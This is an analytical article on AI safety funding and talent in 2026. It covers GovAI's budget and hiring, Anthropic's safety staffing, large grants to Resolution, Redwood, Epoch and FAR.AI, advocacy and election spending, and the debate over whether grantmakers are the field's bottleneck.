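GovAI grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, a record of a 2021 grant, still places it there. GovAI became a centre at Oxford in 2018, but its director, Ben Garfinkel, dates its founding earlier, to about ten years ago. It registered a British company in August 2024, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to London, and it has since been setting up another in Washington.

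GovAI's researchers try to make tests of AI models useful to officials. Companies test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but a government cannot work out from the score how many people might die. In a 2025 GovAI report, Luca Righetti estimated this by combining past cases with experts' forecasts. He considered a system that enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them to plan an attack. He estimated that such a system might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent, or about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar central estimates, but all of them were very uncertain.

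GovAI's staff also work directly with the people who write rules. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. Others have worked on secondment at the British technology ministry and the OECD.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts spending that year at $11.9 million, almost double the 2024 figure. About 60 per cent went on staff and fellows, 20 per cent on offices and equipment, and the rest on contractors, events, travel and similar costs. Staff numbers rose from about 30 to 40, with another six people due in January 2026. Spending rose faster than staff numbers partly because of the new London office, which had one-off fitting-out costs, and a much larger fellowship programme.

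Coefficient Giving is GovAI's main known funder. A list published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, shows $3.5 million in grants for 2024 and two grants totalling $3.44 million in February 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million. The three 2025 grants total $6.24 million, about 52 per cent of GovAI's spending that year. Adding the $756,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended brings the share to 59 per cent. These percentages only roughly indicate how much GovAI depends on the two funders, because grants made in one year may pay for work in the next. The June record also mentions earlier support in May but gives no amount.

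The annual report names Longview Philanthropy as another funder but does not give the amount. It also omits GovAI's total income and reserves, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate GovAI's runway, although they can calculate MIRI's. Charity Navigator's *CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI INC* gives no rating because the site has not received the public data it needs. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)* lists the British company's accounts as due in May 2026, but these would not be enough to calculate the runway because that company is a subsidiary of the American nonprofit. Donors who want to know how much difference a gift would make have to ask GovAI.

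GovAI has plenty of people to choose from for its three-month fellowships. It received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. The annual report gives the number of fellows as 81 in one place and 74 in another. By either figure, fewer than one application in 200 succeeded, although some people may have applied more than once. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the programme.

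GovAI also uses its training programmes to find its own researchers. Its Research Scholars spend a year there, and in 2025 three former scholars took more permanent posts. One of them, John Halstead, now leads the team that studies how people might misuse AI. He took over from Righetti, who moved into more practical biosecurity work. GovAI could fill this senior role quickly because it had already spent time developing Halstead as a researcher.

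GovAI was looking for other kinds of people in late 2026. In October it was recruiting a hiring specialist and a hiring associate, and in November it advertised for a head of hiring. It had also recently taken applications for a chief of staff in Washington, a talent programme manager, and research managers in both cities. Nearly all of these jobs involve choosing, coaching or organising other people. For the head of hiring and three of the other posts, GovAI was willing to consider less experienced candidates for a more junior version of the role. That may mean it does not expect to find many people who can do the full job straight away.

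GovAI's 2026 summer fellowship had a new Applied Track for people with experience in fields such as communications, operations and fundraising. GovAI says the field's most sought-after staff now include operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who can work with policymakers. Applications for the head of hiring post and the 2027 summer fellowships closed on 22 November 2026.

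GovAI will employ an "entrepreneur-in-residence" for a year to start a new organisation, with $150,000 in initial funding from partner funders. The opening had no fixed deadline. GovAI says more money is available for ambitious projects than ever before.

GovAI seems to need experienced managers most. It had enough money to double its spending, and it has built an operations team that it thinks could support up to 30 more staff. Someone who can select good researchers from thousands of applicants, or help ten fellows finish useful projects, would let GovAI use more of the talent it already attracts. One more promising junior applicant would make much less difference, because GovAI could probably fill the place with someone nearly as good. A donation might still matter a great deal if GovAI's reserves are low or Coefficient reduces its support, but both risks are hard to judge because GovAI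 has not published a reserve figure.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and raises money from investors. In June 2026 it announced that it had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* (2026) reports that its previous funding round raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion. That round was about 35 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expected its listed funders to give in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was then running at more than $47 billion a year.

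A donation to Anthropic would make no noticeable difference to its safety work, because its managers decide how much of the company's money to spend on safety and can increase that amount without donors. The work depends much more on who joins the safety teams and how much influence they have inside the company.

The size of those teams is uncertain. Olson's rough count leaves about 170 safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives Anthropic about 5,000 employees, also a rough figure. Dividing one by the other would not give a reliable share, especially since people disagree about which jobs count as safety work.

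Part of that disagreement comes from the difference between safety research and the safety measures in a product. Researchers try to learn something new, such as how to tell when a model is hiding its aims. Other staff use existing knowledge to protect the models and their users by building filters that block dangerous requests, looking for accounts that misuse the service and stopping thieves from copying a model.

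Turning a research result into a working filter takes a lot of engineering. Suppose researchers find a signal inside a model that usually appears when it is helping someone plan an attack. A filter based on that signal might wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day if users have 10 million harmless conversations a day. Engineers have to make the filter fast enough to run every time and check whether attackers can avoid it by rewording their requests. Someone must also decide which warnings should block an answer and which need human review.

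The value of taking one of these jobs depends partly on what Anthropic would do otherwise. It needs good security and reliable filters to keep its customers, so it has a commercial reason to fill those posts. Research with no immediate use in a product may depend more on staff who think it important. However, research findings protect people only when someone uses them, and a skilled engineer may determine whether that happens before a model's release or long afterwards. People also disagree about whether anyone should join such a company at all.

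Anthropic's advertisements show strong demand for the practical work. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 253 Anthropic posts related to AI safety and security. The board labels each post with the main skills required:

| Skill | Share of Anthropic's 253 posts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 45.5% | 115 |
| Software engineering | 41.5% | 105 |
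| Research | 39.1% | 99 |

Many jobs needed more than one of these skills, so a post can have several labels and the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. A person does not need to be a researcher to work on safety at Anthropic, since security specialists were in at least as much demand as researchers.

The figures cover only the Anthropic posts that 80,000 Hours considered relevant, over three years in which the company changed enormously. One advertisement can cover several vacancies or appear more than once. The figures don't include how many people applied or how long each post stayed open. Information security may lead the list because Anthropic finds security specialists hard to hire, or because it needs many of them.

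The Anthropic Fellows programme is another way in for people who want to do research. It pays people from outside the company to work on a safety project for several months, and provides computing power and mentors from Anthropic's staff. Fellows are not permanent employees and are not guaranteed a job afterwards. Since Anthropic funds the programme itself, donations would not create more places. Anthropic could pay for more fellows, but its researchers would need to find time to supervise them.

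### The largest grants of 2026

Some independent nonprofits now receive grants much larger than MIRI's and GovAI's budgets. The largest went to Resolution, which began in June 2026 under the name Sequent and aims to give people much stronger grounds for confidence that a very capable AI system is safe. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported Coefficient's grant in July. The full $160 million would fund MIRI for 20 years at its median budget for 2026.

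NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $108 million of the grant is base funding and the other $52 million depends on whether Resolution meets hiring targets and on its computing needs. Coefficient has therefore committed more money than it is sure Resolution can use.

Many of the first people came from other safety organisations. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names a founding team drawn from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a research nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving had been the institute's chief scientist, and the alignment team had run its Alignment Project. These researchers may well be more productive after the move, since they will have far more money and computing power. But the move did not increase the number of experienced alignment researchers, and their former teams may now need to replace them.

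Resolution plans to use AI systems for part of its theoretical research, so that spending more on computing power would produce more research. It hopes this will reduce its need for people, but it still needs staff. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it invites applications from theorists, engineers, experimental researchers and people who can run an organisation. It also expects to need more funding later.

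Redwood Research has a similar opportunity to grow. Its grant from Coefficient Giving is more than $35 million a year, but Redwood had only ten staff in the 2025 headcount lists. Even if that count was too low, a team of roughly that size could not spend so much on ordinary salaries. Redwood can use some of the money without hiring many more people by raising pay and buying more computing power, both of which Coefficient encourages.

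Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its three-year grant of $68 million. The grant is more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years. Epoch plans to do more work on data and tests of AI models, and start new programmes on the economics of AI.

FAR.AI started growing slightly earlier. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance division and train at least 20 fellows annually. It describes the funders as a diverse group, but most of the money came from Coefficient if the second-hand record of a $28.7 million grant is right.

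These organisations are all trying to expand at about the same time, and they need some of the same people. The table's last column compares one more suitable recruit with a gift that would cover their salary. This comparison is a judgement based on the evidence about each organisation, and it could change if a large grant ended.

| Organisation | Money | Staff and hiring | What would probably help more now |
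|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $8 million median budget for 2026; about $26 million in reserves after the large gifts | About seven people in communications and a separate governance team; wants policy staff, writers and spokespeople | A recruit |
| GovAI | $11.9 million spent in 2025; reserves not given in its annual report | 40 staff at the end of 2025; wants people to hire, coach and manage others | An experienced manager, unless reserves are low |
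| Anthropic | $65 billion raised in one funding round; revenue above $47 billion a year in mid-2026 | Roughly 5,000 staff; strong demand for security, software and research skills | A recruit; it needs no donations |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Ten staff in the 2025 lists | A recruit |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Roughly tripling its capacity | A recruit |
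| Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million with conditions | Hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff | A recruit |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million committed in 2025 | Planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 | A recruit |

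## The view that money is still short

Donors are giving far more to AI safety than they did a year ago, but some people in the field think that safety work is still badly short of money. They point out that safety giving is tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI, and that promising applicants are still turned down for grants. They also argue that the largest funder cannot or will not pay for some of the most useful work, especially political advocacy.

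### Safety giving and industry spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Much of that pays for AI data centres and chips. Manifund's figures for safety funders add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, so the four companies planned to spend roughly $390 for every dollar of safety giving. The ratio was about 720 to one in 2025 and fell because giving more than tripled.

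The ratio worries people because the industry's spending makes AI systems more capable, which leaves less time to study them and write rules. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes a similar comparison with climate change. It estimates that the $9–15 billion donors gave to climate work in 2023 was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. The same climate figure would be only five to eight times Manifund's total for 2026.

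Neither comparison shows what another dollar would achieve. A field could be hundreds of times smaller than the industry it studies and still have more money than it can use well. Data centres cost billions because of the chips, buildings and power they need, while a dozen people with modest computing power can do valuable research on the models that run there. The giving total also omits what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

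Industry spending matters more directly when companies and nonprofits compete for the same thing. If AI companies raise salaries for engineers, a nonprofit has to pay more to hire one. If they spend more on lobbyists and campaign advertisements, groups that want stricter laws may need more money to be heard.

### Applicants who get nothing

One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, paid for the $1 million grantmaking.ai round of summer 2026, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund reports what happened to the 581 applications:

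| Outcome | Applications | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Considered but not endorsed | 347 | 60% |
| Endorsed by reviewers but not funded | 58 | 10% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

The funded projects received an average of $30,303. At that average, the other 58 endorsed projects would have cost about $1.76 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the year's expected safety giving.

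This is good evidence that some small projects lacked money, since reviewers had already endorsed them. But it does not show that the field as a whole was short of money. The organisers' announcement, *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, predicted that billions of dollars would soon arrive and that the field lacked the grantmakers and systems to spend them well, especially on small projects. An endorsement also does not show that a project was a better use of $30,000 than what another funder would have done with it.

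Some of the 58 may have found money later. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, and BlueDot Impact makes grants of up to $20,000 in an average of five days. BlueDot also offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a project or organisation, and decides in about four weeks.

In *help us find founders for new ai safety projects*, Coefficient Giving describes the opposite problem, that neither it nor other funders get promising applications for most of the work they want done. Its examples include security software for AI companies and policy work in countries the field has neglected. Both accounts can be true, because a $30,000 research project is no substitute for a security organisation that nobody has founded.

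### Limits on what the largest funder can support

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, a private foundation, which is a 501(c)(3) organisation usually funded by one family or company. Like every 501(c)(3), a private foundation must stay out of elections, but it also faces a penalty tax if it pays for lobbying. It can pay for balanced research on policy, and it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying.

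A private foundation can give to a 501(c)(4) group, but not for lobbying or election work. It must also check the group beforehand, agree in writing how the group will use the money and collect reports afterwards, a procedure known as expenditure responsibility. *stop donating to ai safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the advocacy network Alliance for Justice as saying that foundations have usually avoided this trouble by giving to 501(c)(3) charities.

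Similar problems affect donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity into which a donor gives irrevocably, choosing the final recipients later. Individuals who give their own money directly have much more freedom:

| Source of the money | Research charity | Lobbying by a 501(c)(4) | Election campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | No | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Rarely | No |
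| Individual American donor | Yes, usually with a tax deduction | Yes, without a deduction | Yes, with a cap on gifts to each candidate |

Coefficient has more legal freedom than Good Ventures. In August 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan 501(c)(4). According to the forum post, that grant was an exception, and concern for its reputation makes Coefficient cautious about political work, especially work that opposes particular companies.

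The post found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025, but that count was too low. A commenter named five more recipients, including GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method. However, the author thought all five were 501(c)(3) organisations, so the correction did not add another large grant for lobbying.

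### The claim that outside gifts do more good

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told potential donors that it could typically recommend gifts "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. By that estimate, $100,000 from a new donor might do as much good as another $200,000 to $500,000 from Good Ventures.

One reason was that Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient thinks are excellent, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Another was that the source of the money matters in politics. A right-of-centre group is more persuasive when its donors are also right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Coefficient also thought that a field so dependent on one funder needed others to correct that funder's mistakes. It admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants,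 and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making some in the meantime. Its last reason was that the whole field had too little money for the size of the risk.

Many groups also want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their income, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. This sounds as though it doubles the value of a gift, but Good Ventures could have spent its dollar elsewhere. Suppose a new donor gives $100,000 and Good Ventures adds the same amount, taking it from the least valuable grants it would otherwise make. The value of the gift then depends on how good the group is:

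| Good the group does per dollar, compared with those other grants | Good done with $200,000 | Good lost elsewhere | Gain from the donor's $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.5 times as much | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 times as much | $600,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The amounts are what Good Ventures would have to spend on its least valuable grants to do the same good. If the group is no better than those grants, the match adds nothing. The group has to be one and a half to three times as good as those grants to reach Coefficient's range through matching alone.

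Coefficient published no calculation for its estimate, and it was recruiting donors at the time. The estimate covers gifts that its staff would recommend to people giving at least $250,000 a year, so someone who sends $1,000 to a well-known research group should not expect the same multiple.

The multiple may also have changed since 2025. If Good Ventures has already funded its best opportunities as its spending has grown, its next dollar does less good, and gifts from other donors look better by comparison. But new donors have begun to fill some of the gaps. The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish branches, funds work in Europe and Asia and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By August, it had raised more than $60 million in 2026, twice what it had raised and spent in its first 18 months.

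### The case for giving to advocacy

*stop donating to ai safety research* uses these limits to argue that individuals should fund political advocacy and leave research to foundations, which can't pay for lobbying as freely. It also argues that AI companies can ignore a safety technique that slows them down or costs them money, but a law can make them use it, and can also give researchers more time by slowing development.

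The post contrasts grants to research and training charities with spending on lobbying. Coefficient gave nearly $40 million to the MATS fellowship in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which the author calls the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), spent $310,000 on lobbying that year. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from work on AI issues in the first nine months of 2025.

Those figures overstate the imbalance between the two sides because they compare a single safety group with everyone who hired a firm to lobby on AI. More than 500 organisations lobbied Washington about AI in the first half of the year, and they did not all want the same thing. But ten safety groups the size of the Action Fund would together have spent only $3.1 million.

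Donors also lose a tax deduction when they switch their giving to a 501(c)(4). From 2026, federal rules allow no deduction for the first 0.5 per cent of their income that donors give, and limit the saving on the rest to 35 per cent for people in the top tax bracket. The table shows the post's two examples.

| | Income of $5 million, gift of $1 million | Income of $3 million, gift of $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
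| Part of the gift with no deduction | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Part the donor can deduct | $975,000 | $0 |
| Federal tax saved | $341,250 | $0 |
| Real cost of the gift to the donor | $658,750 | $15,000 |

The first donor could give a research charity $1 million or a lobbying group $658,750 at the same personal cost. Lobbying would therefore have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. The second donor loses nothing by switching. State taxes and giving shares instead of cash both change these results.

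A commenter named Michael accepted most of the argument but thought the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more than the tax category. MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade Research all do advocacy as 501(c)(3) organisations. He believed such groups were short of money too, except perhaps MIRI, because most large funders dislike advocacy about extreme risks. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens had similarly judged policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research.

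Another commenter had five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in the British government, but had seen only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of looking. A shortage of money would leave qualified people like this with nobody able to pay them, but this is only one person's account. Some advocacy groups also don't take small donations. ControlAI, a 501(c)(4) that has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, was accepting only donations of at least $100,000. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was actively looking for money in autumn 2025, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*.

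### Political money in 2026

Campaigners for stricter AI laws raised a great deal of money for the November 2026 American elections. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertisements as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The industry's best-known group, Leading the Future, had collected $50 million by February and planned to spend up to $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta had announced another $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Public First hoped to raise $50 million and had just received a $20 million pledge from Anthropic.

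Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) behind that effort, beat its target. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It is one of the groups that *stop donating to ai safety research* recommended as neglected.

The two sides' spending turned out to be close:

| | Groups favouring stricter rules | Leading the Future |
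|---|---|---|
| Spending reported by 20 October | $39.0 million | About $34 million |
| Total given after the election | More than $63 million, for Public First | At least $54 million |

The first row is the sum of CNBC's figures for primaries and general elections, which come from federal filings and are cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The second row comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own figure for its side. The groups favouring stricter rules were ahead on both measures, although neither row includes Meta's money.

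Leading the Future also received no new donations in the quarter before the election, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give the group another $25 million after employees objected.

Spending more did not guarantee a win. Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future's side spent about $8 million against him, and he lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, against at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These totals are weak evidence of which group spent its money better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote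 state AI laws in California and Colorado.

Election money does not necessarily reach the groups that lobby between elections. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can often block one without a majority. Campaigners need people who can spend months explaining a proposal to legislators and negotiating its wording, and money spent on a super PAC's advertisements does not pay for that work.

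Public First's money also came with conditions and depended heavily on one AI company. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Anthropic barred the group from using the company's first $20 million to influence federal elections. Public First Action passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from other, unnamed donors. A group that wants to halt advanced AI development can't count on similar support from a company that does it.

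### Where money is still short

The growth in giving is the strongest evidence against the view that the whole field lacks money. Even without Manifund's uncertain $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation, expected giving in 2026 is 2.8 times the 2025 total. Some of that money will be spread over several years and some is counted twice, but most of the largest research organisations now have more trouble hiring than fundraising. A small gift to one of them would probably make little difference.

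Dustin Moskovitz has also worked around some of Good Ventures' limits. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts his personal fortune at about $11 billion, separate from roughly $10 billion in the foundation. He can spend his own money without following the rules for private foundations. In 2026 he gave to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and to MIRI, which Good Ventures had stopped funding. His co-funder in that round, Jaan Tallinn, openly favours restrictions on AI such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches.

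But advocacy groups cannot rely on that fund, because it tried to limit their share of the 2026 round. Moskovitz's involvement also leaves them dependent on a donor whose money already supports much of the field.

Lobbying groups without a wealthy backer are probably still short of money, particularly if they oppose the AI companies or want a halt to development. Small new projects probably are too, although a few million dollars would meet much of their need. Donors to either have to choose carefully, because a group that is short of money would not necessarily use it well.

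Gifts to election candidates are different because the law limits how much each person can give. A billionaire can outspend thousands of people through a super PAC, but cannot replace their separate gifts to a candidate. The campaign also controls this "hard money" and can spend it on staff and events as well as advertisements. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. *stop donating to ai safety research* repeats that estimate without checking it. Gifts to candidates are public, and only American citizens and permanent residents can make them.

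## The view that grantmakers and founders are short

Some people at the large funders think AI safety has plenty of money but too few people who can turn it into useful work. They want more grantmakers, and more founders to start organisations that donors could fund.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, made the case for grantmakers in May 2026, when he was trying to hire some. As Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, sets it out, the argument goes like this:

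1. Donors have more money than they can place. Dozens of philanthropists hope to give or invest tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance over the next several years.
2. Each grantmaker moves a lot of money. A new one at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and might move more than $100 million.
3. An unfilled post leaves that money idle. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to, so when a strong candidate turns down an offer, it may have nobody else to appoint. The money will then "just sit in an account for another year".
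4. People who can assess projects, or bring new ones about, are therefore the scarcest thing in the field.

An empty post costs less than the full $30 million, because money that sits for a year can still be granted later. If a year's delay made grants 10 per cent less useful, for example, the cost would equal $3 million. It would be much higher if AI transforms society within a few years, or if new money arrives so fast that grantmakers never catch up.

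### How much money each grantmaker moves

The usual estimate of the number of grantmakers comes from Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient and then joined the Astralis Foundation. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers worldwide. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised it to perhaps 70 to 90.

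Dividing the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects its listed funders to give in 2026 by 30 to 60 people gives $31–62 million each. The same sum for 2025 gives $9–19 million. But 60 may be too low by now. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams and another 10 people in Longview's AI programme, although some of them probably manage others or do related work. Its broader staff figures include a share of each funder's operations and communications staff:

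| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | $9 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | $8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10, plus 12 part-time recommenders | $6 million |
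| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | About 1 | $40 million |

The last column, calculated from the other two, varies so much because funders work differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders each directed about $5 million while working part-time. Coefficient investigates more closely but makes some very large grants. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $298 million, and two grantmakers recommended Redwood's $70 million. Dollars moved per person is therefore a poor measure of how much good another grantmaker would do.

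Better evidence comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team, which tripled its headcount in about a year. Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, reported that the team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), he wrote that the team thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. If so, when the team was granting $40 million a year, it was short of people to find good projects rather than short of good projects.

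However, the team was assessing its own work, and many of the grants were less than a year old. Mendel did not explain how he made the comparison, and he was also recruiting. Coefficient had also admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical grants, so the new staff may have found a backlog of easy choices that later recruits will not have.

Coefficient's decision to close its open call for AI governance proposals is more concrete evidence of a shortage. It wanted staff to spend more time creating new organisations, though Muehlhauser said it would have preferred to have enough people to do both. Hazell also regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals he thought were probably good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them properly.

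### The exchange between Muehlhauser and Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and has sometimes been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In April 2026 he asked Hazell why funders did not simply hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them.

Hazell replied that Coefficient had little trouble getting such people to apply, but more trouble finding people with perhaps six or more years of experience who could set a strategy, build a team and manage others. Funders were also cautious about giving anyone influence over so much money. A busy manager cannot check a grantmaker's judgement as easily as they can review a researcher's paper before it is shared. Hazell added that Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

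Alexander returned to the subject on 17 May in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He complained that organisations say they desperately need people, then turn away thousands of very smart applicants who have put in a lot of effort, so he had mostly stopped urging suitable friends to apply. He thought that if Coefficient wanted people with six years' experience, it should say so in its advertisements.

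He was also puzzled that money could sit idle. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards. He had not thought hard about the list and offered it only to show that such groups were easy to find.

Alexander was also puzzled by SFF, which takes on temporary recommenders, some with less than six years' experience in AI safety, who spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to groups like these. He reasoned that if this works and is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too. If it is too hard for such people to do well, SFF is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how SFF could be doing good while Coefficient was urgently seeking grantmakers and these groups still lacked money.

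Muehlhauser replied the next day that he did not fully agree with Hazell about experience. He said some roles needed it, but general grantmaking roles often suited people straight out of university, and he named four members of his team who had started that way. He could take on only so many recent graduates without more experienced managers.

He would not discuss particular organisations, but he gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient rated highly might still be short of money. The right-hand column below is a judgement about whether hiring would solve the problem.

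| Muehlhauser's reason | Would another grantmaker at Coefficient help? |
|---|---|
| The group wants more of its money to come from other donors | No, it needs other donors |
| More money would do some good, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires | Only by helping the group to plan something better |
| The group has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient cannot keep checking | Yes |
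| The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Yes |
| Coefficient has just approved a large grant and the news has not spread | No, the group already has the money |

These reasons answer much of Alexander's objection. He had claimed only that the five groups would do more good than harm with the money, and a funder can reasonably require more than that. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most within the past year. SFF can also help while Coefficient is short of staff, by funding groups that want a second donor or that Coefficient has not had time to consider.

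But only two of the reasons support the claim that money goes unspent because there are too few grantmakers. Hiring more staff at Coefficient would not help a group that wants to depend less on Coefficient. And if Coefficient holds money back because a project falls below its standard, the cause is its choice about what to fund.

Even the queues could be shortened somewhat without hiring. Coefficient Giving says a typical investigation takes one to three months, so it could hardly reinvestigate every group a few times a year. But it could investigate familiar groups less thoroughly, and a commenter called Buhl asked why it did not. Hazell replied in June that funders did seem to be accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Coefficient's changes that spring were also meant to let each grantmaker handle more grants.

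Muehlhauser's strongest answer was that he expected his team to spend probably most of its time working out strategy and creating new organisations. SFF mostly responds to applications, which takes much less time. So Coefficient could need more staff even if it gave Alexander's five groups $50 million tomorrow. But this changes the argument, because Coefficient would then lack projects it wants to fund, and another grantmaker would help only by getting such projects started.

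The complaint about rejected applicants got a weaker answer. Coefficient had extended its deadline to 24 May, saying too few people had applied. In June a rejected applicant posted an email from Coefficient saying it had received more than 1,500 applications for the round, which also covered biosecurity. Successful candidates tended to have worked on these subjects before, proposed good projects and reasoned well under uncertainty. Hazell had explained that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior, but that being bright was not enough. Another commenter later claimed that the four recruits Muehlhauser had named all went to Harvard or Oxford.

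It is quite possible that 1,500 people applied and very few were suitable. When someone asked why Coefficient did not offer the job to the runner-up, Muehlhauser said that it sometimes did, but would not go below a certain standard, partly because managers' time was scarce. Mendel thought that seriously lowering the standard would do gradual, long-term damage, though he accepted that the team might be getting the balance wrong. But an advertisement that stresses how badly Coefficient needs people, without making the standard clear, will encourage many people to spend hours on an application with little chance of success.

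### Whether more grantmakers would lead to more good projects

Marcus Abramovitch, who runs the Falcon Fund at Manifund, tested the claim with rough arithmetic. He assumed 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, which makes 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. He thought an average grantmaker should be able to handle more than that.

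A Coefficient grantmaker replied, in a personal capacity, that 1,400 was probably too low and that the comparison should include everyone who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Grantmakers also advise the organisations they support and help them find key staff. Abramovitch was not convinced. He wrote that if there was a lot of money and little to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and do the work themselves.

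Aaron Scher of MIRI explained in a comment under Muehlhauser's post why the answer depends on how many strong applicants there are:

| | Little money | A lot of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers choose the best, and the field may not need many of them | Grantmakers can fund most applicants, but someone must still weed out harmful projects |
| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should raise money or do other work | Grantmakers are useful if they can create good projects |

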